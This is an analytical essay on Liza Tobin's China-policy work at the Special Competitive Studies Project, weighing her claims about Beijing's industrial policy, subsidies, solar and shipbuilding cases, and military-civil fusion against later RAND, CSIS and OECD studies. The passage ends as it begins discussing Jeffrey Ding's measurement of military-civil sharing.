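# Liza Tobin on Beijing's AI and technology ambitions: the work at the Special Competitive Studies Project

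## Liza Tobin, SCSP and the 2022 report on national competitiveness

Liza Tobin is an American analyst of China's economic and technology policy. She argues that the Chinese party-state (the Communist Party and the government, military and state bodies it controls) runs innovation, trade and military modernization as one strategy, and that the United States could lose its lead in artificial intelligence, chips and manufacturing as a result. She set out much of this argument while working at the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a Washington nonprofit that advises on technology competition with China.

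According to *Liza Tobin*, an undated biography from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, Tobin worked as an analyst at the Central Intelligence Agency and as a senior adviser at US Indo-Pacific Command, the military headquarters whose area includes China and Taiwan. Tobin also served as China director at the National Security Council, the White House body that coordinates foreign and defense policy, under Donald Trump and Joe Biden, and contributed to both presidents' China strategies. Tobin was SCSP's senior director for economy from 2021 to 2025, then became managing director of Garnaut Global, a firm that advises on geopolitical risk, with fellowships at the Jamestown Foundation and CNAS.

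The Council on Foreign Relations' near-identical biography, *Liza Tobin*, names former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt as SCSP's founder and Tobin as a member of the founding team. SCSP grew out of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress set up to study what AI meant for national security and which finished its work in 2021. Schmidt and SCSP's chief executive, Ylli Bajraktari, wanted to use private money to extend that work from AI to all strategically important technologies. They modeled SCSP on a 1950s study of national policy that Henry Kissinger directed for Nelson Rockefeller. They divided the staff into six panels, on technology platforms, the economy, society, foreign policy, defense and intelligence.

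### What losing would mean

SCSP's *Mid-Decade Challenges to National Competitiveness*, published in September 2022, set out the project's agenda in just under 190 pages. Its main claim is that the United States could lose the technology competition with China, and that the years from 2025 to 2030 would largely decide the outcome.

SCSP begins by asking the reader to imagine that the United States has lost the technology competition with China. In this scenario, Chinese companies capture most of the jobs and profits from the next wave of technology. Countries that rely on Chinese networks and platforms, including some US allies, will not risk opposing Beijing in a crisis. Governments copy the Chinese model of surveillance, and the open internet breaks up. Beijing annexes Taiwan, then cuts off America's supply of rare earth minerals and of the most advanced chips, 92 percent of which came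 from the island. The US military is crippled, and the country falls into a depression.

SCSP calls a losing scenario "plausible" but doesn't estimate its probability. It also groups a military risk with several commercial ones. The most serious risk on the list, the loss of Taiwan's chips, would follow from a successful invasion regardless of market shares in cloud computing or social media, so a reader could accept that danger and still doubt the rest.

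The report cites the history of three "battlegrounds", microelectronics, fifth-generation wireless networks (5G) and AI, as evidence that the United States had already come close to losing. In microelectronics, the US share of world manufacturing had fallen to a historic low, while a few companies in East Asia made all the high-end chips. Congress responded in 2022 with the CHIPS and Science Act, a $280 billion package that included $52 billion for semiconductor production and research.

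In 5G, Chinese suppliers were on their way to controlling the hardware for large parts of the world's networks, and no American company had a rival product ready. The largest supplier, Huawei, is the usual example of a national champion, a company that the state backs to advance its policy and win market share at home and abroad. Washington slowed the Chinese advance with diplomatic warnings about dependence and with export controls, which ban the sale of listed goods and know-how to foreign buyers or require a license for it. In 2020 it used these controls to cut Huawei off from leading-edge American chips.

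SCSP's case that the United States fell behind is weaker for AI than for chips and 5G, where American industry had lost ground. SCSP recounts that in 2017 some 280 million people in China watched the program AlphaGo beat their Go champion 3–0, and Beijing began investing in a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. The United States had no equivalent plan until the national security commission wrote one four years later. But AlphaGo was the work of DeepMind, a London laboratory that Google owned. SCSP shows that Washington was slow to write an AI strategy, which is a less serious failing than the losses in chips and 5G.

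SCSP chose the years 2025 to 2030 partly because of the American calendar. A presidential term would begin in 2025, and by then the first results of the effort to rebuild chip manufacturing would be visible. The choice also reflects a judgment about Beijing. SCSP argues that key parts of China's military and economic plans have to succeed within the decade, because an aging population and slower growth will narrow its options afterward. Chinese leaders know this, so they may take greater risks before 2030. The military was meanwhile building the capacity to invade Taiwan. To support the claim that China's options will narrow, SCSP cites Fathom Consulting, an economics firm it had commissioned to compare the American and Chinese economies up to 2035. SCSP acknowledges that technology might ease these constraints. If automation can make up for a shrinking workforce, China will be under much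 less pressure to succeed within the decade.

### Governing AI as a way to compete

SCSP treats rules for AI as part of the contest. A society gains from AI only if people adopt it, and either a backlash after a serious harm or heavy regulation could stop adoption. A country that avoids both would grow faster and could offer a model to governments that would otherwise choose between the EU's and China's.

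The report sets out four principles for governing AI. The United States should regulate AI by sector, because the risk depends on the use. It should rely on existing regulators, such as those for medicines and aviation, and modernize them. It should concentrate on uses with serious consequences, and it should make full use of tools other than regulation. The priorities include data privacy, limits on particular uses of facial recognition, and some recourse for people treated unfairly by an AI system.

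The second point is the contested one. The economist Anton Korinek had argued in a 2021 Brookings paper for a new agency to regulate advanced AI. SCSP sided with the legal scholars Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Aziz Huq, who doubted that one regulator with wide power over a general-purpose technology would be effective. It was warier still of Europe's proposed AI law, judging that compliance costs "might stifle innovation" and citing a US Chamber of Commerce article that put the cost of a quality management system at up to $400,000. SCSP published all this less than three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Its principles apply to uses of AI, so they work well for a medical scanner or a loan-approval program but less well for a single model with many uses, which no existing agency would naturally regulate.

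### Tobin's part, and the Economy Panel's diagnosis

The September report is a collective work. Its contributor list includes Tobin among 24 people under "Panel Teams", in alphabetical order and without a title. The list does not link Tobin to the chapters on AI governance, defense or intelligence.

Tobin's link to SCSP's work on the economy is firmer. In November 2022 the Economy Panel expanded its chapter into a separate report, *Restoring the Sources of Techno-Economic Advantage*. The report lists Tobin first among six panel staff, as senior director, followed by David Lin, Warren Wilson, Tooba Awan, Brady Helwig and Katie Stolarczyk. Four outside advisers assisted them, including Matt Pottinger, who had been Trump's deputy national security adviser, and Robert Atkinson, the head of a Washington think tank on innovation policy. Tobin led the team, so it is fair to hold her responsible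 for its conclusions, though the list does not show who wrote which passage.

The panel thought the economic competition was "America's to lose". US stock markets were worth $52.2 trillion in July 2022, nearly four times China's. American companies had invested about three times as much abroad as Chinese ones since 2005. The United States had the most innovative universities and a growing workforce, while China's population was about to shrink. The United States also had dozens of treaty allies, and democracies together produced more than 60 percent of world output.

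But the panel also listed warning signs, two of which are the most important. The first is slow growth since 2004 in US productivity, the output an economy gets from each worker or machine. SCSP took this to mean that new technologies were not yet spreading through the economy. That point is considerably weakened by a footnote, which says that productivity growth had also slowed in other rich countries and in China, and that economists disagree about why. Slow growth may be a good reason to want better policy at home, but it isn't evidence that China is pulling ahead.

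The second is manufacturing. Between 2000 and 2010, a third of American manufacturing workers, nearly six million people, lost their jobs, and the sector had since regained fewer than two million of them. The United States once ran a trade surplus in advanced technology products, but in 2021 it ran a deficit of $197 billion. The jobs and trade figures come from a White House strategy. The deficit covers trade with the whole world, so it cannot by itself show how much the United States depends on China. The panel had better evidence of China's share of the damage in a study by the economist David Autor and colleagues, which attributed roughly 60 percent of the manufacturing jobs lost between 2001 and 2019 to competition from Chinese imports.

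The panel blamed changes within the United States as well as Beijing. Until the 1980s, large American corporations did their own research, with federal help, and took the results into mass production. That system had broken up by the 1990s, before China joined the World Trade Organization. Investors then turned to software, which needs less capital and pays back sooner. In 2021, venture capitalists put about ten times as much into software as into hardware. American scientists did the basic research behind lithium-ion batteries, solar panels and drones, but factories in East Asia now make these products.

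Much of this rests on official statistics that a reader can check, from bodies such as the US Geological Survey and the Department of Energy. The Fathom work, which SCSP paid for, is harder to assess. SCSP cites it for claims as different as the innovativeness of democracies and the effects of automation, and Fathom's database of investment deals includes the firm's own estimates when a deal's price is not public. The rest is expert judgment, including SCSP's calls on which country leads in which technology, which it presented as initial assessments. By August 2022 SCSP had held 26 panel meetings with more than 225 experts, and it warned that not all of them would endorse the result.

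### Five pillars

The panel's remedy was a "techno-industrial strategy", SCSP's term for targeted public and private investment in key technology sectors, combined with measures against Chinese practices. SCSP had responded in September to the standard objection that governments are bad at picking winners, arguing that the state can set a demanding target and let companies compete to reach it. Its example was Operation Warp Speed, in which the government chose three types of Covid-19 vaccine, backed two companies for each, and had vaccines in ten months. That is a good precedent for a single urgent product that the government will buy, but chips and batteries have to find commercial customers for decades. The panel accepted that some of the money would be wasted.

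The first pillar, production, is about secure access to the materials and parts that other technologies need. Many have both civilian and military uses. Rare earths, for example, go into iPhones and F-35 fighters. The United States had reopened a mine in California, but in 2019 it still shipped nearly 98 percent of its rare earth output to China for processing. SCSP wanted the Pentagon to stockpile enough for its major weapons programs. It pointed out that Franklin Roosevelt's rubber reserve had given American industry 18 months to develop a synthetic substitute. A stockpile would also give new mines and magnet factories a guaranteed buyer.

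"Pipes" means digital infrastructure. China had built its 5G networks sooner than the United States, and they ran faster. The panel thought either country could still lead in using 5G, for instance in factories and ports, and that the United States had an advantage because it had released more unlicensed radio spectrum than any other country. It proposed doubling federal funding for 5G test areas from $50 million to $100 million, a very small sum compared with the $65 billion Congress had voted for broadband in 2021.

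Under "people", the panel asked Congress to raise the annual limit on H-1B visas, the main work visa for skilled foreigners, from 85,000 to its earlier level of 195,000. It also asked Congress to replace the visa lottery with selection based on applicants' value to strategic industries. The case for more engineers is strong, but the numbers behind it are imprecise. In September, SCSP projected a shortage of more than 70,000 chip workers, and in November it projected more than 90,000, citing the same two sources both times.

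The fourth pillar concerns American power in finance, and its name changed from "preserve" to "project" between the two reports. The panel worried that China's digital currency and payment systems would be cheap for its trading partners to use and hard for Washington to sanction. It proposed a national commission to study digital finance. The evidence could support little more than a study, because the dollar was involved in almost 90 percent of foreign exchange transactions, the renminbi made up less than 3 percent of global reserves, and SCSP itself thought the dollar safe in the medium term.

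The last pillar, "pushback", turns from repairing the American economy to restricting China's. One proposal was to screen American investment in Chinese technology. The *Wall Street Journal* counted 58 deals in China's semiconductor industry involving US firms from 2017 through 2020, and the panel believed that the investors' advice and contacts often helped more than their money. It suggested that an American investor should not fund a Chinese start-up if export controls would have covered the same technology had an American company developed it. Fathom's modelling found that blocking Chinese takeovers would slow China at negligible cost to the United States, but those are investments in the opposite direction, so the finding does not directly support this proposal.

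SCSP did not call for a complete break. In September it had recommended starting where dependence was most dangerous, with dual-use technology and critical infrastructure. Tobin also favors this order, which she calls selective disentanglement. The case for these steps depends on how much harm Chinese policy does, and SCSP claimed more than its evidence supported. It wrote that China inflicts yearly damage on the United States that "far exceeds" the economic output of Virginia, but conceded in a footnote that no single estimate of the total exists. The closest figure it had was a range for intellectual property theft of $225 billion to $600 billion a year. Even the top of that range is barely above Virginia's 2021 output, which SCSP put at $591 billion. To support its claim, SCSP would have to add the cost of subsidies, closed markets and forced technology transfer, practices that Tobin groups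 together as "brute force economics", and it had no total for those.

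## Party plans, spending figures and industry cases: how Beijing directs innovation

SCSP could not calculate the total harm that Chinese policy does to the United States. Tobin's *China's Brute Force Economics* (2022), an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, describes the methods behind that harm. She argues that Beijing uses these methods, which she calls "brute force economics", to win its national champions a dominant share of world markets. Tobin wrote the article while at SCSP but published it as her own view. The words "brute force" came from Erik Britton of Fathom Consulting, the economics firm SCSP had hired.

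Tobin accepts that part of China's success has ordinary causes, such as private enterprise, investment in infrastructure and a very large market. Her distinctive claim is that China's unfair practices are part of one long-term strategy backed by the whole party-state. She supports this claim with party documents, spending estimates and the histories of particular industries.

### What the plans establish

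The earliest of Tobin's main documents is a 15-year plan for science and technology that China's cabinet published in 2006. Its priorities included integrated circuits, industrial biotechnology and mobile broadband, and it centered on "indigenous innovation", the policy of replacing imported advanced technology with China's own. In 2010 Beijing chose seven "strategic emerging industries" to support. Made in China 2025, which followed in 2015, alarmed Washington because it came with explicit market-share targets.

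The 14th five-year plan, for 2021 to 2025, added a policy called "dual circulation". Tobin describes it as one-way decoupling, in which China depends less on the world for critical technology while the world depends more on China. She cites testimony by Matt Pottinger, an adviser to SCSP's Economy Panel. *China's Techno-Industrial Strategy in the Xi Era*, a study by DiPippo, Sine and Lenain (2026) for the research organization RAND, defines the policy more mildly, as putting domestic demand first while staying engaged with foreign markets. Tobin's description is a judgment about Beijing's purpose, and her better evidence for it comes from speeches by China's leader, Xi Jinping. In 2016 Xi said that China's greatest strength was a socialist system that could pool resources for a major mission, and in 2021 he called technological innovation "one of the main fields of international strategic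 competition".

Tobin infers from these dates that China's drive for self-reliance is not a reaction to recent tensions with the United States. The chronology supports her, since the 2006 plan came 12 years before Washington imposed tariffs on Chinese technology and banned sales of components to the telecoms company ZTE. "Self-reliance" was already a slogan in Mao's Great Leap Forward, which began in 1958.

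Tobin is right that the United States did not start China's drive for self-reliance, but a policy of denying China technology can still speed it up, and she does not weigh that drawback. In *The Power of Innovation*, a report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, Kennedy (2026) argues that in 2006 indigenous innovation meant developing some technologies within a global system. Self-reliance became an explicit goal only in the 14th plan, after the American restrictions had begun, and Kennedy concludes that the restrictions clearly accelerated the drive. Many Chinese firms had gone along with it grudgingly, because foreign technology was better, but that changed when the restrictions meant they could no longer count on getting it. DiPippo and colleagues at RAND counted phrases in Chinese academic journals and found that references to self-reliance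 grew faster between 2015 and 2025 than references to any of 12 other policy goals.

Tobin acknowledges that ambitious goals do not guarantee success, that industrial policy has led to waste, and that progress is hard to measure in an opaque, autocratic system. She advises "caution and humility". Kennedy compared the targets in China's five-year plans with the outcomes. China missed its target for research spending as a share of GDP in four consecutive plans from 2001 to 2020, though never by more than a quarter of a percentage point. It beat the target in the next plan, by which time the share had doubled.

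Results vary more for individual products. Tobin (2025) points to industrial robots in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, which she gave after leaving SCSP. Beijing wanted to make 150,000 robots a year by 2020, and factories made 237,000. Kennedy offers the ballpoint pen as a counterexample. In 2015 China's premier complained that the country had to import the tips, and the government gave producers more than $20 million to develop their own. A state-owned steelmaker announced success two years later, but imports were still growing in 2023.

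### Force, ruthlessness and scale

Many countries protect and subsidize their industries, but Tobin argues that three features set China apart. She uses "force" to mean that the party can direct companies, banks, diplomats and intelligence agencies toward the same goal. To illustrate this, she gives an estimate of $248 billion for one year's spending on industrial policy.

"Ruthlessness" is Beijing's disregard for the harm its policies do to other countries. Tobin's example is Sinovel, a Chinese company that stole wind turbine technology from its American supplier AMSC. AMSC lost almost 700 jobs, half its workforce, before a US jury convicted Sinovel in 2018. The verdict is solid evidence of theft, but Tobin claims that such acts are part of a state strategy, and she does not show that Beijing ordered this theft.

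"Scale" is the simplest of the three. No other country can shut foreign companies out of a market of 1.4 billion consumers. The RAND study gives this point more support. China's manufacturing trade surplus is about 10 percent of its GDP, similar to the figures for Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, but it causes more friction because China's economy is larger than those four combined. DiPippo and colleagues attribute the surplus to weak domestic demand and a cheaper currency as well as industrial policy.

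The $248 billion is an estimate for 2019 from *Red Ink* (DiPippo, Mazzocco and Kennedy, 2022), a CSIS study that the US State Department funded. The researchers chose 2019 partly to avoid the distortions of the pandemic. In 2022 Tobin wrote only that the figure covered "a single year". In her 2025 testimony she dated it to 2022, which cannot be right, because CSIS published the study in May of that year.

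The figure covers direct subsidies, tax breaks, state money for research, cheap credit and land, state investment funds, and financial relief for state-owned companies. DiPippo, Mazzocco and Kennedy left out infrastructure, education and farm subsidies to count only support for particular firms or industries. They also left out measures they could not price. Their estimate of 1.73 percent of China's GDP is therefore a minimum. South Korea came second among the eight economies in the study with 0.67 percent, and the United States spent 0.39 percent.

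Other estimates are higher. Kennedy later loosened the assumptions and arrived at 4.9 percent, or about $700 billion a year, as The Wire China reported. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) put the figure at roughly 4 percent in 2023. DiPippo and colleagues at RAND warn that the IMF's number may be too high, because the IMF assumes that unlisted companies receive support at the same rate as listed ones.

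Tobin's claim that China far outspends other large economies holds even on the lowest of these estimates. But *Red Ink* measures only what Beijing spent and leaves aside whether the spending helped or harmed anyone. The year of an estimate also matters because, according to the RAND study, direct subsidies, tax breaks and government procurement have leveled off or fallen since about 2022, as local governments ran short of revenue. Beijing now relies more on investment funds and on orders to companies, which spread the cost beyond the public budget and make it harder to measure.

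### How China came to dominate solar power

Solar panels are the clearest of Tobin's industry cases. American companies first brought the technology to market, and Beijing made it a priority in the 2006 plan. Chinese manufacturers obtained foreign technology, while the state supported them generously and favored them over foreign competitors. They then expanded until production was more than double domestic demand. Prices fell, and the manufacturers dumped the surplus on foreign markets at unfairly low prices. American and European producers laid off workers, lost market share and eventually closed. China's share of world solar cell production rose from 7 percent in 2005 to more than 80 percent.

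Tobin also raises two problems that panel prices don't reflect. The policy scholar David Hart found that cheap Chinese panels discouraged investment in other kinds of solar technology, so there is probably less variety today. Much of the world's polysilicon, the main raw material for panels, comes from Xinjiang, where the Chinese government uses forced labor. Countries that want to expand solar power quickly therefore find it hard to avoid complicity in it.

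This history shows that state support came before Chinese dominance, but not how much of the fall in prices came from subsidies and how much from large, efficient factories. DiPippo and colleagues note that Beijing often backs industries that are already growing, so the state may have reinforced a success rather than created it. They also cite the best evidence on Tobin's side, a 2026 analysis by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. It found that subsidies explained about 22 percent of the gains in world market share made by expanding firms, but 60 percent for Chinese firms. The subsidies did not bring significant gains in productivity or profit. This fits Tobin's account well, because it suggests that the money increased firms' market share without making them better companies.

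Chinese solar manufacturers went on undercutting each other, whereas in the usual pattern of predatory pricing a company drives out its rivals and then raises its prices. In June 2025 the *People's Daily*, the party's newspaper, named solar among the industries suffering from price wars and copycat production. Beijing has gained capacity and influence over the supply of panels, but without monopoly profits for its companies.

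Tobin describes a similar pattern in other industries. She attributes Huawei's rise to an estimated $75 billion in state support, a protected home market and decades of intellectual property theft, over which US prosecutors charged the company in 2020. In shipbuilding, she says, state support of about $132 billion between 2010 and 2018 helped raise China's share of the world market from roughly 10 percent in 2002 to around 50 percent in 2021.

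Because Tobin chose industries in which China had succeeded, these cases cannot show how often the method works. She also cites one broader study, by the economists Xiao Cen, Vyacheslav Fos and Wei Jiang. It found that when China's five-year plans favored an industry, the same industry in the United States tended to have fewer new firms and lower output, employment and earnings. This is a correlation, and Chinese planners may have favored industries that were already leaving the United States. Still, the study is better evidence of harm to American industry than a few well-known cases.

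### Absolute and comparative advantage

Tobin also makes an argument about trade theory. A country has an absolute advantage in a product if it needs fewer resources than another country to make it. It has a comparative advantage if it gives up less of other goods to make it. Suppose a Chinese worker needs one hour to make a solar panel and two hours to make a machine part, while an American needs four hours for either. China has an absolute advantage in both. But China gives up two panels for each part it makes, while the United States gives up only one, so both countries gain if Americans make parts and trade them for panels.

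Tobin does not reject this theory, but she argues that it does not describe trade with China, because Beijing pursues absolute advantage for itself rather than greater welfare for everyone. Put that way, the argument is weak. No country can have a comparative advantage in everything, whatever its government wants, and the gains in the example do not depend on China's goodwill. If Beijing subsidizes panels, Chinese taxpayers cover part of the price for American customers.

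But the simple theory takes each country's costs as given and assumes that trade will continue. Tobin's case is much stronger where those assumptions fail. In some industries, costs fall as factories grow and workers gain experience, so a subsidy that wins early orders can create an advantage that outlasts the subsidy. The country that lost the orders also loses the skills it would need to re-enter the industry. Tobin makes the point about skills, and DiPippo and colleagues list solar, batteries, electric vehicles, telecoms equipment and drones as industries of this kind. This is a good reason to worry about those industries, but it has little bearing on ordinary trade with China.

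The other assumption fails in a crisis. Tobin compares American dependence on China with Europe's dependence on Russian energy before the invasion of Ukraine. China has threatened several times to cut off the rare earths that American fighter aircraft need. This is Tobin's best argument because it holds even if every purchase was a bargain at the time. It is stronger for goods whose loss a buyer would feel sooner. A country without rare earths may not be able to finish its aircraft, but one that cannot buy new solar panels still gets electricity from those it has. So although the solar industry shows very well how Beijing wins market share, it does little to show why that is dangerous.

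### Success, waste and central control

Two studies from 2026 help check Tobin's account. The RAND researchers used Chinese policy documents, official statistics and company filings to map 18 policy instruments, from subsidies to overseas industrial parks. They set out to explain how the system operates and did not fully assess how well it works. Kennedy drew on eight years of research, including interviews with executives and officials, and on data about research spending, patents and scientific papers. Kennedy and DiPippo both worked on *Red Ink*, so their later studies are not independent checks on the $248 billion figure, but they are more useful for judging what the money achieved.

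DiPippo and colleagues at RAND judge that industrial policy made a meaningful but uneven contribution to China's technological rise. It worked best once a technology was close to commercial use, when state support helped companies grow faster. Kennedy sorts industries by whether China succeeded and whether it disrupted the industry worldwide. China did both in electric vehicles, succeeded without much disruption in pharmaceuticals, caused disruption without succeeding in advanced semiconductors, and did neither in commercial aircraft. Kennedy expects this variation to last. The two studies partly disagree about aircraft, since DiPippo and colleagues count the entry into service of China's C919 airliner as an achievement, though a technical milestone may not be a commercial success.

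Both studies also found considerable waste. The RAND researchers cite an IMF estimate that industrial policy has cost China up to 2 percent of GDP by misallocating resources, and firm-level research in which more productive companies were less likely to receive subsidies. Kennedy adds that Beijing has too many priorities, that provinces protect local companies, and that weak firms stay in business too long. Tobin is right to mention waste, but these costs are not large enough to undermine her argument, and a government that wants power as well as growth might well accept them.

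The findings on central control are a bigger problem for Tobin's account. Xi has moved authority over finance and technology into party commissions, but local governments still carry out most industrial policy. Their officials win promotion mainly through economic growth, so many provinces back the same industries. In 2025 Xi complained that officials everywhere proposed projects in AI, computing power and new-energy vehicles, and asked whether every province should be developing them.

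DiPippo and colleagues argue that this duplication, which Beijing now treats as waste, also produced the fierce competition that made Chinese batteries, solar equipment and electric vehicles cheap. Kennedy writes that commercial successes often happen "in spite of government policies". If they are right, Tobin describes Beijing's aims accurately but overstates how far Beijing directs the results, and tighter control from the center could make China a weaker competitor. Neither study can prove this, because researchers cannot observe a China without industrial policy and have little data on local governments or unlisted companies.

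### Selective disentanglement

The United States brought 27 cases against China at the World Trade Organization and won every one that was decided, but China's behavior did not improve. Tobin therefore wants Washington to focus first on its own choices, then on those of its allies, and to expect little from trying to change Beijing's.

Tobin's policy of selective disentanglement, a gradual reduction of economic ties with China, has three parts. The United States would build on its universities, its appeal to foreign talent and other strengths that China cannot easily match, much as SCSP proposed in its techno-industrial strategy. It would stop supporting China's technological rise. It would also shift trade toward friendly countries, starting with small groups of them that close their markets in a given industry to Chinese companies unless they meet strict conditions. Tobin admits that shifting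 trade will be difficult because American voters and legislators have become skeptical of new trade agreements.

For the second prong, Tobin proposes that the United States withhold material support from China if that support would speed up China's military modernization, help Beijing use technology to abuse human rights, or weaken American and allied high-tech industries in the long run. She would also shift the burden of proof to American companies, which would have to show that a transfer was harmless before going ahead, because any technology might reach the army under military-civil fusion, China's strategy of linking civilian and military research.

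Tobin saw growing agreement in Washington on the military and human rights tests, but much less on competitiveness. The competitiveness test is also the hardest to apply, because almost any sale of advanced technology could help a future competitor. Refusing the sale can also hurt American companies. Tobin cites research by Robert Atkinson showing that companies innovate less when Chinese practices shrink their markets and profits. Export controls could have the same effect on American companies that lose Chinese customers.

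Tobin singles out biotechnology as a field that the United States still leads, and wants officials to examine Chinese takeovers of American biotech companies more closely and often restrict them. She points to the genomics company BGI, which bought a leading American gene-sequencing firm in 2013 and later became the world's largest genetic research organization. Kennedy thinks that China is advancing in pharmaceuticals without major disruption, and that American industrial policy in this field might do more harm than good. He too favors restricting some technology transfers, under a policy he calls "calibrated coupling". But he thinks that America's own technological progress matters at least as much as its lead over China, while under Tobin's third test a shrinking lead is itself a reason to act.

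## Case studies against measurement: does military-civil fusion work?

Tobin's case for putting the burden of proof on American exporters depends on how well military-civil fusion works. In *Beyond Fusion*, Tobin, Goldman and Kurata (2024) argued that the strategy had already succeeded, and noted that China specialists had been reluctant to judge it. Addis Goldman worked on SCSP's economy team, and Katherine Kurata was a director for intelligence there. The three adapted the essay from their longer chapter for *The PLA's Long March toward a World-Class Military*, a book about China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) edited by Frohman and Rausch (2025) for the National Bureau of Asian Research, a US research organization. All three had left SCSP by the time the book appeared.

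### From fusion to a "national strategic system"

From the early 1980s to the mid-1990s, Chinese leaders mainly wanted arms factories to make civilian goods. The five-year plan for 2001 to 2005 promoted industries that could make both military and civilian goods. In 2007 Hu Jintao, then China's leader, called for "military-civil fusion with Chinese characteristics". Xi Jinping made fusion a national strategy in 2015, and in January 2017 he set up a central commission to guide it, with himself in charge.

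Below the commission, almost every province and city formed a fusion committee under party officials. Beijing had also been creating "demonstration bases" since 2009, industrial clusters where companies, laboratories and state arms makers share resources in fields such as aerospace, electronics and new materials.

Beijing began to play down the term "military-civil fusion" in 2019, at first in response to American criticism. Neither the five-year plan for 2021 to 2025 nor Xi's report to the 2022 party congress mentions it. Beijing now prefers the phrase "integrated national strategic system and capabilities", which means a system for mobilizing all the state's economic, scientific and military resources behind national goals.

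Tobin and colleagues see no retreat in this. Xi used both phrases together in 2017, and a party newspaper explained a month later that the integrated system was the end goal of fusion. Cheung (2023), in *National Strategic Integration and the Building of China's Strategic Power*, describes the new system's structure as opaque but finds that the fusion commission oversees its design and coordination. The case for continuity is good. But in their chapter for Frohman and Rausch, Tobin, Goldman and Kurata also write that the rise of the new phrase "affirms the successful implementation" of fusion. That doesn't follow, since a government may drop a slogan because the policy disappointed or because the slogan was attracting foreign sanctions.

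### Satellites, ships and supercomputers

The first case is BeiDou, China's satellite navigation alternative to the American Global Positioning System (GPS). It began as a military system in the 2000s, achieved global coverage by 2020 and now has more satellites than GPS. The essay gives the number in operation as 58 and the chapter gives it as 45, and neither explains the difference. BeiDou guides Chinese warships and weapons and also serves phones, cars and disaster relief. China no longer depends on a navigation service that the US military runs, which is a large strategic gain.

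It is less clear that fusion produced the gain. The chapter acknowledges that GPS also began as a military system and spread to civilian users. The United States paid for those satellites to serve its armed forces, then opened the signal to everyone, decades earlier.

In shipbuilding, China went from 5 percent of the world's merchant tonnage in 1999 to first place in both commercial and military ships in 2023. The US Office of Naval Intelligence puts its shipbuilding capacity at 232 times that of the United States. The ratio is so large partly because American yards build very few merchant ships. The way Chinese yards operate is better evidence about military-civil fusion. China's newest aircraft carrier, the *Fujian*, shares assembly facilities with commercial ships, some of them for foreign customers. One state-owned group, China State Shipbuilding Corporation, has a quarter of the world's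 commercial market and also builds for the navy. Technical agreements with Japanese, South Korean and German firms gave Chinese yards advanced designs, and Chinese law directs commercial shipping companies to support the military.

Shipbuilding is the strongest of the cases, because commercial orders help to pay for yards and workers that the navy can use in a war. But the chapter calls China's dominance "a direct product" of fusion policies, and supports this by quoting what it describes as a report from the US Trade Representative. The document is a petition asking that office to act against China's shipbuilding industry, so the petitioners had a strong reason to present the industry's rise as deliberate policy.

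The Chinese military's National University of Defense Technology developed the Tianhe supercomputers under a state research program dating from 1986. Oil companies and the genomics company BGI now use them. Tobin, Goldman and Kurata expect Tianhe to help the military with code-breaking, secure communications and weapons simulation, but they present these mostly as future breakthroughs. So far, the clearest transfer they describe is from the military to civilian companies, while the controversy over export controls is about transfers from civilian companies to the military.

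### Drones, biotechnology and the pandemic

Drones are a better test of that other direction, though only the chapter discusses them. The Chinese company DJI makes about 70 percent of the world's consumer drones. It has taken money from investors linked to the military, despite claims to the contrary, and both sides in the war in Ukraine have used its drones. The chapter credits civilian manufacturers with helping China's military to field many kinds of drone. But its main military example is the GJ-11 stealth drone, which came from an aircraft design institute and an aviation group in the established defense industry. The chapter does not trace any component or technique from DJI to the GJ-11.

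On biotechnology, the essay says only that large Chinese companies work closely with the military. The chapter gives details about the WuXi group, which makes and tests drugs for other companies. By 2013, more than 1,000 of WuXi AppTec's 7,000 employees were Communist Party members. A US congressional committee found that the company had received investment from several military-linked funds, one of which exists to invest in military-civil fusion. WuXi has also done joint research with a military medical university and a military hospital.

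These links are real, but they are weak evidence of a military payoff. The two joint papers that the chapter cites are about failed samples in laboratory analysis and disinfectant residue on endoscopes. The chapter also quotes Chinese military writers on enhanced soldiers, brain-controlled weapons and pathogens that would target particular populations. These writings are a good reason to watch the field closely, but they describe ambitions rather than anything China has built.

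The last case is the response to Covid-19. One aim of fusion is to link military mobilization with civilian emergency management, and party commentators praised the pandemic response as proof that this worked. Tobin and colleagues recognize the praise as propaganda. As their own evidence, they note that neighborhood surveillance systems from the pandemic were still in place in mid-2024, and that the military used robot dogs, originally a commercial product, to shout orders at residents. This shows that the party can mobilize companies and local officials to control its own population, but the pandemic did not test whether it can move troops and supplies under attack.

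### Would it have happened anyway?

*Beyond Fusion* concludes that military-civil fusion has succeeded "by the metrics that matter most for U.S. interests", including who leads in vital technologies and who would win a war. Tobin and colleagues concede two obstacles to further success. One is China's deteriorating economy, at a time when democracies are limiting its access to foreign technology, investment and markets. The other is the American lead in AI, which they thought was growing as of mid-2024. They expected Chinese progress to continue, but more slowly.

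Few dispute that China's military has become much stronger. But *China's Sweeping Ambitions for Building World-Class Military Power* (Frohman and Rausch, 2025), the introduction to the same volume, reports that Chinese leaders do not yet consider their forces world-class. It lists shortfalls in jet engines and quiet submarines, corruption that extends to weapons procurement, and a lack of recent combat experience. Better access to civilian technology would not fix several of these problems.

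It is harder to show that military-civil fusion caused these gains. BeiDou was under way, and China's share of shipbuilding was rising, years before Xi made fusion a national strategy in 2015. Tobin's own earlier figures show the shipbuilding share growing from 2002, five years before Hu's speech. Xi's policies may have sped up both, but the authors give only a starting point and an end point for shipbuilding, which cannot show whether growth changed after 2015. They also do not compare industries that fusion favored with similar ones that it didn't.

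They could reply that 2015 is the wrong date, because fusion only gave a new name to something Beijing had been doing for decades. That is fair, and it makes the timing fit, but it changes the claim. The success would then be the result of 40 years of Chinese industrial policy, and it would be little evidence of what Xi's commission, committees and demonstration bases added. The chapter comes close to accepting this when it calls fusion "an industrial strategy" at its core and offers China's industrial dominance as the best proof that it works. By that definition, nearly any successful Chinese factory is evidence for fusion. Tobin had also already used shipbuilding as an example of brute force economics, so the same industry is now offered as evidence for two explanations.

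China's military also struggles to measure whether fusion works. It judges fusion policies by their "contribution rate", or how much a person, weapon or technology adds to the fighting power of the whole force. Its researchers complain that they have no standard way to generate equipment requirements and that scenarios covering every weapon system are hard to design. Outsiders have far less information, so they should be at least as cautious in judging fusion's results.

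### Measuring how much the two sectors share

Another approach is to ask how much the civilian and military sectors share. In an April 2025 paper, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding compared this sharing in China and the United States across four channels: research, technology and know-how, facilities, and investment. He found that China was well behind the United States.

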